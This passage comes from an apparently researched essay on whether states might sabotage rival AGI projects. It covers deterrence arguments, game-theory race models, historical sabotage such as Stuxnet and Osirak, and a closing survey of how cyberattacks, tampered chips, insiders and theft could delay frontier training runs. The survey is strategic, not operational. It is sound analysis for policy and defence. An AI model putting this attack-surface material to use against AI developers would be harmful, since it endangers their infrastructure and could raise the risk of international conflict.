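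This is a strong argument against the fear of conquest, because an attacker would have to stop every one of the defender's nuclear weapons. It is weaker against other fears. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize less vital territory, as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a time. Efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could also be dangerous. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. Loss of control is one of the two main dangers that MAIM is meant to address, and nuclear missiles would not protect a country from a rival's runaway AI.

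An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that mutual assured destruction would no longer deter anyone in a winner-takes-all race to AGI, because governments would consider losing their sovereignty worse than destruction. This argument holds only if the winner could take away the sovereignty of a country that still had its missiles, which Fearon disputes.

### What leaders believe

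An attack could still happen even if Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders think it can do. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail would have the same reason to strike as one that was correct. But Mueller adds that the government would also have to conclude that force was a good way to deal with the problem, given the likely consequences.

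Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at RAND have worked out in more detail when a government might reach that conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the four variables in the final version of their study:

- **The expected shift in power.** A large, fast and lasting shift gives a rival more reason to act than a small or slow one. If armies and economies take years to absorb AI, the country behind can hope to catch up.
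- **How well prevention would work.** A project that depends on a few vital sites is a tempting target, whereas one spread over many hardened data centers is not.
- **What prevention would cost.** The main cost to fear is escalation to a general war.
- **Whether conflict looks inevitable.** A government that expects its rival to attack or blackmail it later has less to lose by fighting now.

The pressure to attack is therefore greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, expect this to happen quickly, and think whoever develops it first will stay ahead. Even then, they would have to believe that an attack could succeed without starting the war they feared. Leaders would have to hold all these beliefs at once, which is presumably much of why Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,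 judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion.

Both versions also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A country that already had AGI would know what it was worth, and might have better weapons and less fear of retaliation. Most discussion of sabotage instead imagines a desperate follower attacking the leader. Since the United States is ahead, the finding suggests Americans should worry that their own government, as well as Beijing, might be tempted to attack.

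Leaders need their advisers to tell them if AI may become extremely powerful, but Clark points out that convincing them could make them more willing to attack. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises showed the same link between belief in AI's potential power and willingness to attack.

### When an attack would pay

As a rough calculation, an attack is worthwhile for a government if it would avert a greater expected loss than it would cause. The expected loss averted is the chance that the rival gains a dangerous lead, multiplied by the loss this lead would cause and by the share of that loss that sabotage would avert.

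Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a dangerous lead, which would cause a loss of 100, and sabotage would avert 40 percent of that loss. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 × 0.4 = 12. Suppose too that the operation and its diplomatic consequences would cause a loss of 2, and that a 2 percent chance of a war with a loss of 400 adds an expected loss of 8. The benefit of 12 slightly exceeds the total expected loss of 10, so the attack would be justified on these numbers. But the numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

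| What changes | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Sabotage averts only 0.2 of the loss | 6 | 10 | No |
| The attacker's nuclear weapons would halve the loss | 6 | 10 | No |
| The chance of war is 4 percent | 12 | 18 | No |
| The chance of a dangerous lead is 0.6 | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| The chance of a dangerous lead is 0.6, but sabotage averts only 0.2 of the loss | 12 | 10 | Yes |

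The share of the harm that sabotage averts depends mostly on how long it can delay the rival's program. Intelligence agencies would know least about the chance of a dangerous lead, and a government that is frightened enough will attack even when it expects sabotage to work badly.

An attack may be better than doing nothing but worse than the government's other options. If stealing the rival's research would avert 0.3 of the loss at a cost of 1, theft would bring a net gain of 8, compared with 2 for sabotage. The calculation also covers only the attacker's own interests, so an attack could benefit the government that orders it and still be illegal or do great harm to people in other countries.

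### What the game models find

The calculation above takes the rival's project as given, but each country's decision to race depends on what it expects the other to do. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to study that decision. In their basic model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*.

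If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

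(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Each country then does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, they face a coordination game, in which each is content to go slowly as long as it expects the other to. For example, with *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 16, so a shared cost of 10 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 20 makes it a coordination game.

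Even in the coordination game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country is enough to create the full danger, *c*, so a country that holds back alone loses ground without reducing the danger. They acknowledge that the answer could change if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one.

The model does not include sabotage, but a country that could disrupt its rival's accelerated project would have a better chance of winning at the slower pace. At *x* = 0.4, accelerating alone is worth 8 instead of 16, which is less than a shared cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Supporters of MAIM hope for roughly this result, but sabotage would have to work without adding much to *c* by making war more likely.

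Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Each country earns something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If countries commit to one pace, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is what each earns per round when both go slowly and *F* is what a country earns by accelerating alone. With the earlier numbers and a shared cost of 10, *C* has to exceed *F* by only about 0.7 if there is a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in the round. If the chance is 50 percent, *C* has to exceed *F* by 6. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that *C* would exceed *F* at all, since a developer that releases better models sooner usually earns more.

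Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to cheating by accelerating permanently. With that threat in place and AGI unlikely to arrive soon, restraint can last if both countries do better by going slowly together than by racing each other. But a country can punish cheating only if it can detect it.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), does include sabotage, and its results are gloomier. In the simplest version of its game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has a reason to sabotage the other. Both do so, and they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope instead that the threat of sabotage will make carrying it out mostly unnecessary.

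Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Repeated rounds can have the opposite effect in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so it would be unwise to rely on either result without checking its assumptions. The two papers agree on what could help. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing dangers to everyone, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

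Katzke and Futerman think those dangers are already large enough to make racing irrational. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption for the sake of argument but see it as a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give the United States such an advantage, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An advantage that large would probably require extremely fast progress, which would make the AI harder to control. Whoever controlled it would also have as much power over Americans as over foreigners.

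In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three circumstances. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race against it. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because preventing China from keeping pace through stolen American research would give it more reason to attack.

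Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the coordination game in the RAND model. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table reverses this last pair, which would make holding back better even against a rival that races, but their text makes clear that they mean the payoffs given here.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine.

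That threshold is low, and it depends on payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival would not race. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In their example of how trust fails, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A US government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction would build it.

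### How the race looks from Beijing

The argument that racing invites attack also depends on China's leaders seeing an American lead as a mortal threat. At a CNAS event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not already been more destabilizing. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and had listened to American AI companies, he would find that lead nearly intolerable. The panel largely left the question unanswered. AEI (2025), which reported the exchange, pointed out that Chinese policymakers care much more about putting AI to use soon than about AGI.

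Other specialists broadly agree. Chan (2026), a China scholar at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. According to the journal American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Another school, which recent national planning documents mention, expects progress to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, and tends to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. A government that held either view would have little reason to bomb a data center to stop a rival's next training run.

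The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues instead that Beijing now considers AGI both attainable and necessary, and is combining its pursuit with the spread of AI through the economy. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but this is better evidence of Alibaba's views than of the Politburo's. In his CNAS report, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's pursuit of AGI and concludes that the truth is probably a messy and still-changing mixture of all four.

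In a Tsinghua University essay collection for foreign readers, Xiao, Sun and colleagues discuss cooperation with the United States on AI safety and the two countries' different paths to AGI. Such writing shows that some Chinese experts want cooperation, but it is poor evidence of what the leadership would do if it felt threatened. Neither these essays nor the Guancha article, which was about bombing data centers, shows how Beijing would respond to MAIM.

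Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private company, which would make an American lead less frightening. But Patell and Guest cite research that provides some evidence against this. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

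So Beijing probably does not yet see the American lead as a reason to attack, though a dramatic advance could change its mind quickly. Patell and Guest point out that before attacking, Beijing would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten China's survival. If Beijing put the chances at 0.75, 0.8 and 0.5, each assuming the one before, the combined probability would be the 0.3 used in the calculation above. If the United States persuaded Beijing to lower the last figure to 0.25, the expected benefit of an attack would fall from 12 to 6, well below the cost. Beijing would not have to be certain of American goodwill, or believe it would last forever, since China might expect to catch up eventually.

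Beijing would still be hard to persuade, because promises bind a dominant country weakly and American intentions could change with a new president or the temptations of so much power.

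## What past sabotage of weapons programs achieved

Whether attacking a rival's AI project is worthwhile depends heavily on how long the attack would delay it. No public case involving AI exists to measure, so strategists draw on the history of attacks on weapons programs. Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an Iraqi reactor. Most of these past attacks hit their targets but did much less to stop the programs, and at least one probably made the targeted country more determined.

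### Preparing Stuxnet

Iran had thousands of centrifuges in an underground plant at Natanz. Centrifuges spin uranium gas fast enough to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted attacking the plant. Most public knowledge of the operation, code-named Olympic Games, comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the journalist David Sanger. *Operation “Olympic Games”* (Kamiński, 2020) relies heavily on his account.

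Planning for the attack on Natanz began in 2006. American intelligence planted software at Siemens, the German company that supplied the plant's control equipment, and used the software to learn how the plant worked. Israel contributed its own intelligence. The two countries then built a replica of the plant, using centrifuges that Libya had given up in 2003, and wrecked some of them to test the worm. Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so the attackers relied on people with physical access to carry the worm in. Some of those people apparently did so unknowingly, through carelessness.

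Stuxnet briefly pushed the centrifuges past their safe speed, let them run normally for weeks, and then slowed them down, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, finds that the attackers behind Stuxnet probably spent far more than Iran did, mostly on intelligence. Much of what they needed to know was passed between engineers without being written down, so hacking alone could not have supplied it. The security analyst Ralph Langner, whom Schneier (2013) quotes in *More on Stuxnet*, estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

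Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, later wrote that everyone knew such sabotage would slow Iran without stopping it. Kamiński thinks Stuxnet was also meant to keep Israel from bombing Iran. Israel had reportedly asked for bunker-busting bombs in early 2008, and the Americans refused but offered it a part in the sabotage. By that measure Stuxnet may have done fairly well, since Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025.

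### How much enrichment slowed

The usual figure for the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, is an inference from international inspectors' quarterly reports. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its Natanz enrichment plant in November 2009. By the next report, in February 2010, it had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups in one section of the plant, a total of 1,804 machines. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concludes from these reports that about 1,000 had broken. Up to 10 percent of these centrifuges break in a normal year, so Iran seems to have lost more than a normal year's worth in a few months.

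Stuxnet was a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation for the centrifuge failures at Natanz. It was unclear whether the plant used the components that the worm looked for, and poor manufacturing could have caused some of the failures. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that a software attack had created problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same three months. It stayed well below what the machines could produce in theory, and after February 2010 Iran needed more raw material for each kilogram of product, which suggests that something was still wrong. Iran also briefly stopped enrichment that November, perhaps to clean its systems.

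Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from less than three months (Slayton) to about a year (Kamiński, following a later study by Albright and others). Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that Iran may have benefited overall. Part of her reasoning, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), is that the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix.

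A rough calculation favors the lower figures. If Iran had gone without 1,000 of its 8,692 centrifuges for a whole year, it would have lost about 11.5 percent of a year's output, or six weeks. Losing all 1,804 disconnected machines for a year would have cost it 11 weeks. To get to a year's delay, one has to assume that Stuxnet also held back Iran's expansion, or kept its engineers busy hunting for a fault they could not find. Both are plausible. (The calculation also treats every installed machine as a working one, which flatters Iran.)

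The damage is hard to see over a longer period. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew about tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but sabotage did not cripple the program.

### Discovery and Iran's response

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found the Stuxnet worm. A programming error had probably let it out of Natanz, and it reached more than 100,000 computers around the world, including some at the oil company Chevron. It did little harm outside Natanz because its makers had designed it to act only on particular equipment. Albright and his co-authors worried that hostile countries would feel justified in attacking American infrastructure, possibly with a modified copy of the worm.

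Iran did not complain to any international body about Stuxnet. It replaced the broken centrifuges, installed more, and invested in its own cyber forces. In 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and others disrupted the websites of American banks. Many analysts consider these attacks partly a response to Stuxnet, though Iran had other grievances, including sanctions.

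### Sabotage that makes engineers doubt themselves

For months, Iranian officials blamed the broken machines on bad parts and incompetence, and they fired some of their own scientists. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) argue in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* that this loss of confidence had a greater effect than the physical damage, and they use a game-theory model to work out when it might lead a country to give up its weapons program.

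In the model, a government threatened with sanctions abandons its program if the chance of success looks too low to justify the cost. Secret sabotage makes that chance look lower than it is. Suppose sanctions would cost 40 percent of what the program is worth, so the government should quit if its chance of success is below 40 percent. Suppose also that sabotage makes every program's chance of success look two-thirds as high as it is. A government that thinks there is a 10 percent chance its rival can do this will abandon programs whose true chance of success is as high as 57 percent. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival can do this will discount its failures and quit only if the true chance is below about 41 percent.

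Covert sabotage works best on a victim who doesn't suspect it. Once the victim is certain of it, the attacker gains nothing but has to keep attacking, because the victim now assumes sabotage and would become overconfident if the attacks stopped. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which every government is supposed to know that its rivals are willing to sabotage AI projects. A developer that expects tampering can blame it for a disappointing model, which gives the developer a reason to train another. Overt attacks would not have this problem, since they stop a project by breaking something.

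Vićić and colleagues see some support for the model in Iran's behavior. Iran became more willing to negotiate after the operation began, and in 2015 it agreed to give up nearly all its enriched uranium and much of its enrichment equipment. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the talks would have happened anyway. Oil sanctions and the election of a new president in 2013 are at least as likely to have persuaded Iran, given that Stuxnet was public knowledge by late 2010. The agreement shrank the program far more than Stuxnet had, until the United States withdrew in 2018.

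The evidence from later incidents is better. After a fire at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel. When a blackout hit the plant in 2021, during new negotiations, Iran's foreign minister promised to fill the plant with more advanced centrifuges.

The public record may be missing the most successful operations, since researchers did not describe fast16, a sabotage tool from 2005, until April 2026. It altered the results of high-precision calculation software and spread through a facility so that every computer would give the same wrong answer (The Hacker News, 2026). A second analysis, covered in *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (The Hacker News, 2026), found that it targeted simulations used in designing nuclear weapons. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks it was probably American and was used against Iran. Of the known cases, it is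 the closest to quietly corrupting an AI training run, but nobody outside the governments involved seems to know whether it delayed anything.

### North Korea's missiles

In 2014 President Obama reportedly ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program to make launches fail. Only one of the first eight tests of the Musudan missile, all in 2016, succeeded. But new missiles often fail, and Vićić and colleagues report that officials and experts disagree strongly about whether anyone seriously attempted the sabotage.

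If the United States did try to sabotage North Korea's missile program, the effect did not last. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into American interference. Iran had turned on its engineers, but Kim built luxury apartments for his and held rallies in their honor. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested missiles that could probably reach the United States.

### Heavy water and Osirak

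During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water for a reactor, and their main source was the Vemork hydroelectric plant in occupied Norway. The first British attempt to destroy it, in November 1942, failed when both gliders crashed, and German forces executed the survivors. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment, along with about 500 kilograms of heavy water. They had excellent information because a scientist who had helped design the plant was working with the Allies.

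The Germans had the Vemork heavy water plant in Norway running again within months of the February 1943 sabotage. After American bombers attacked it that November, Germany gave up production there and tried to ship the remaining heavy water home. Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

The Allied sabotage campaign denied Germany the heavy water and is a fair example of persistent sabotage working against a single bottleneck. But German officials had already decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and the Allies did not learn how far behind Germany was until late in the war. They were probably right to act on what they knew, even though they spent lives stopping a weapon that Germany was not close to building.

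In a single afternoon in June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The reactor had not yet started operating, and Iraq never got plutonium from it.

The aftermath of the raid is the main historical argument against preventive attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraqi sources, argues that before the raid Iraq had no committed weapons program, only research that might have led to one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started one in secret. By often-cited figures, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to 7,000. The raid also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, a slower and harder route to a bomb, but by 1991 Iraq was fairly close to having one. Foreign governments did not know about most of the new effort until Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

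On balance, the raid on Osirak seems to have replaced a visible nuclear program of uncertain purpose with a secret effort to build a bomb. Defenders of the raid can argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait, but inspectors and French technicians at the reactor would have made it hard to divert plutonium unnoticed.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A leaked preliminary American assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon said one to two years. On February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the two countries attacked again and began a much larger war. One of President Trump's stated objectives was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*

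There is no official public figure for the delay since then. In June the Israeli commentator Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put it at three to five years. In August the Hebrew edition of Ynet quoted experts who thought Iran could still make a bomb in under a year. These estimates are partly compatible, because rebuilding the ruined plants could well take years, but Iran may not need them to make a first bomb. It seems to have kept its uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors estimated in February that Iran had about 970 pounds of it, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few more weeks of processing, as Jakes (2026) reported in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*. Most of it was stored near Isfahan, but Iran has barred inspectors from its most sensitive sites, so nobody outside the country can be sure where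 it is now.

The best current estimate is therefore that Iran's enrichment industry has been delayed by several years, but a single crude weapon by perhaps less than a year, if Iran can get at the uranium. In November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai took the similar view, in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), that the strikes had significantly delayed the program but that Iran could still rebuild it.

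Iran may also want a bomb more than it did. The strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American intelligence reportedly believes that he had opposed building nuclear weapons and that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is far more interested. The Russian state outlet Vesti, relaying a New York Times report, adds that Iran has moved some of its centrifuges into a fortified underground complex. In September a new report raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026)

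The attacks did not make Iran easier to negotiate with. American analysts concluded in July that continued strikes were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September they thought Iran was prepared to prolong the war and was considering a major escalation, partly because of its leverage over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, Ynet reported in *US intelligence* (2026). Iran's retaliation had already reached commercial data centers in the Gulf.

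### The attack that Washington decided against

In the early 1960s American officials feared a nuclear China much as some now fear a rival with superintelligence. President Kennedy was especially worried. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

The State Department's planners studied an attack on China's nuclear facilities and argued against it. They thought that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that an attack would at best delay the program, since the United States might not know about every facility. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

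The doubts about intelligence were justified. In August, American analysts had predicted that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year. They also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. An attack on the plutonium facilities would have missed the material for the first bomb.

China did not become the reckless nuclear power that Kennedy had feared, and President Nixon visited Beijing within eight years of China's first nuclear test. The United States had expected an intolerable shift in power and had the means to attack, but it did better by living with the shift, though one good outcome does not prove that waiting is safe.

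### Comparing the cases

| Case | Delay | Intelligence needed | The target's later effort | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water, 1943–44 | A few months after the raid; production ended after the bombing | Inside knowledge of one plant | Germany repaired the plant, then gave it up | Hard to separate from the wider war |
| Osirak, 1981 | Uncertain; Iraq was fairly close to a bomb by 1991 | The reactor's location and schedule | Much larger, and secret | No direct military response |
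| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | From almost nothing to a year | Years of spying and a replica plant | More centrifuges and better security | Probably cyberattacks on banks and Aramco |
| North Korean missiles, from 2014 | Unknown, perhaps none | Unknown | Long-range missiles by 2017 | None known |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Perhaps under a year for one bomb, several years for the industry | Good on buildings, poor on the uranium | Centrifuges moved underground; more interest in a bomb | A regional war |

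Targets usually continued their programs and often tried harder, but the attacks did not necessarily cause the extra effort. Governments tend to attack the programs that worry them most, which belong to states already determined to build a weapon. Iraq is the strongest evidence that an attack can increase effort, because it seems to have committed to a bomb after the raid.

Delay was most useful when the attacker had a plan for the time gained. The Allied campaign against Germany's heavy-water supply only had to delay the German nuclear program until Germany lost the war. The delay from Stuxnet, however short, at least overlapped with negotiations that led to real limits on Iran's nuclear program.

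### Where AI programs differ

AI development moves much faster than uranium enrichment. Stuxnet took about three years from plan to damage. In that time, an AI developer may replace its chips, software and best model several times, so that much of what the spies had learned would be out of date. But a short delay would also matter more in AI. A three-month delay hardly mattered to a nuclear program that had been running for decades, while it would remove a third to a half of an American lead of six to nine months.

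Iran's uranium survived attacks on the buildings that produced it, and finished model weights would be even harder to destroy because they are easy to copy and fit on ordinary storage. But a developer that lost a large share of its chips might wait longer to replace them than Iran did to replace its centrifuges, because Iran could make its own centrifuges and very few companies can make the best AI chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that AI projects are probably both easy to see and easy to sabotage for as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

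All the programs in the table belonged to governments, but most frontier AI projects belong to companies. Investors might abandon a company that kept losing its training runs, which would make sabotage more effective than it was against Iran. But the experience of Iraq suggests that an attack on an American or Chinese company could backfire by persuading a government that had left AI largely to the market to take over the work, fund it without limit and hide it.

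The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which limits how much of this history applies to them. Germany, Iraq and Iran had none when their enemies struck, and American officials considered attacking China before its first test. North Korea did have them, but the reported attacks on its program were covert and may never have happened. Lindsay, whose 2013 article on Stuxnet is among the most detailed scholarly assessments, argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because they let a government act without starting a war. He also concludes that they slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Stuxnet fits that pattern, since two of the world's most capable intelligence services aimed it at a much weaker country. A Chinese operation against American AI developers would face a far stronger opponent than Iran.

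## What cyberattacks could do to a frontier AI project

Past sabotage mostly delayed its targets, and an attack on a frontier AI project would probably do the same. The length of the delay would depend mostly on how soon the developer noticed the damage and how quickly it could make repairs. Developers have had plenty of practice at repairs, because large training runs often break down on their own.

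### Ordinary breakdowns

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. During one 54-day stretch, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, about once every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One broken chip could force the whole job to restart because all the chips have to work in step. But software handled nearly all of these faults, with engineers having to intervene significantly only three times, and the chips still spent more than 90 percent of the period on useful training.

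Newer clusters are larger and break down more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes Meta's experience with about 100,000 chips, where something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting everything took 10 minutes, which left 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44 percent. The paper's solution was to divide the chips into groups that each train a copy of the model, so the others can continue while one restarts. This shortened the pause to about 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80 percent.

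Checkpoints limit how much training is lost in a crash. Developers training at this scale commonly save one every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, according to *PHOENIX* (2026). A crash loses about 17 minutes of computation on average, plus 10 minutes if everything has to restart. Even with a full restart each time, an attacker would have to crash the run about 380 times to set it back by a week. Smaller projects may save less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that 23 abnormal stops on a cluster of 504 chips each lost just under an hour of training.

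Faults that produce no error message are much more troublesome. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 38,236 failures with clear symptoms and 5,948 without, over three months at TikTok's parent company. Engineers typically detected the clear ones in about a minute and traced them within 15 minutes. But when some chips began making arithmetic errors without reporting them, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible. Such errors also spread, because the chips combine their results at every step.

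Meta had similar trouble. Salpekar and his co-authors traced 37 interruptions caused by bad numbers to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion numbers suddenly jumped to absurd values.

These figures probably overstate how well a developer would cope with an attack. Nobody was trying to hide those faults, whereas a saboteur would try to hide any faults they caused and might also attack the backups or the recovery software.

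### What an attacker could damage

| Target | What the developer loses | When it would notice | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Progress since the last sound checkpoint | At once after a crash; perhaps weeks after subtle tampering | Restores clean code and an older checkpoint |
| Training data | Trust in the model, possibly some of its ability | During testing, or never | Removes the bad data and retrains |
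| Model weights | Its lead, if a thief copies them; the model, if an attacker destroys every copy | Perhaps never after theft; at once after deletion | Restores deleted weights from backups; cannot undo a theft |
| Chips | Computing power, or accurate results | At once if they stop; hours or longer if they miscalculate | Uses spares, then waits for new chips |
| Power and cooling | The use of a whole site | At once | Repairs the equipment or moves the work |
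| Staff and suppliers | Secrets, and confidence in people and parts | Often late | Investigates and replaces them |

Power and cooling failures are the hardest to hide and do the least harm to the model. The checkpoints survive, so the developer mainly loses the use of the site until it is repaired. Repairs could take many months if several large power transformers need replacing, because manufacturers build them to order. A developer with a second site could continue there, though it would have to take chips away from other work.

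Spreading one training run across several places also helps. Meta's largest cluster occupies more than one building, and Salpekar and colleagues keep each group of chips within a single building. If one building lost power, training could in principle continue more slowly on the groups in the others. But the buildings are near each other, and an attack on a power supply they shared could stop them all. Sites in different regions would be safer from such an attack but harder to train across, since signals between Meta's buildings already take about 30 times as long as signals within a rack.

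Attackers could also make chips less reliable without stopping them. Hendrycks and colleagues place cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often on the covert step of their escalation ladder. If the chips in Meta's improved system failed every 9 minutes instead of every 18, with a 3-minute pause each time, they would do 12 minutes of useful work in every 18 instead of 15. A 90-day run would then take about 112 days. The developer would notice the extra failures but might blame the manufacturer for a while.

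Attackers could also make chips give wrong answers. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a hardware attack on Nvidia chips that would distort the calculations used in training, according to the Foreign Affairs essay *America's Endangered AI* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone exploited the weakness before the researchers identified it. Attacks on chip factories, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also list, would delay later projects more than the one already under way.

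An insider can get around many of the defenses that keep hackers out. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets. Suppliers are a risk too, because developers depend on free software written by outsiders and on parts from many countries. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Chinese components could give hidden access to American data centers, and that reducing this risk involves hard trade-offs.

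A company's methods are easy to steal but hard to destroy, because a thief needs only one source of them and a saboteur would have to eliminate every source. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can convey some of them. A developer that lost a model and every backup could therefore train another, though this would take perhaps a few months and a great deal of computing.

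### Poisoned data

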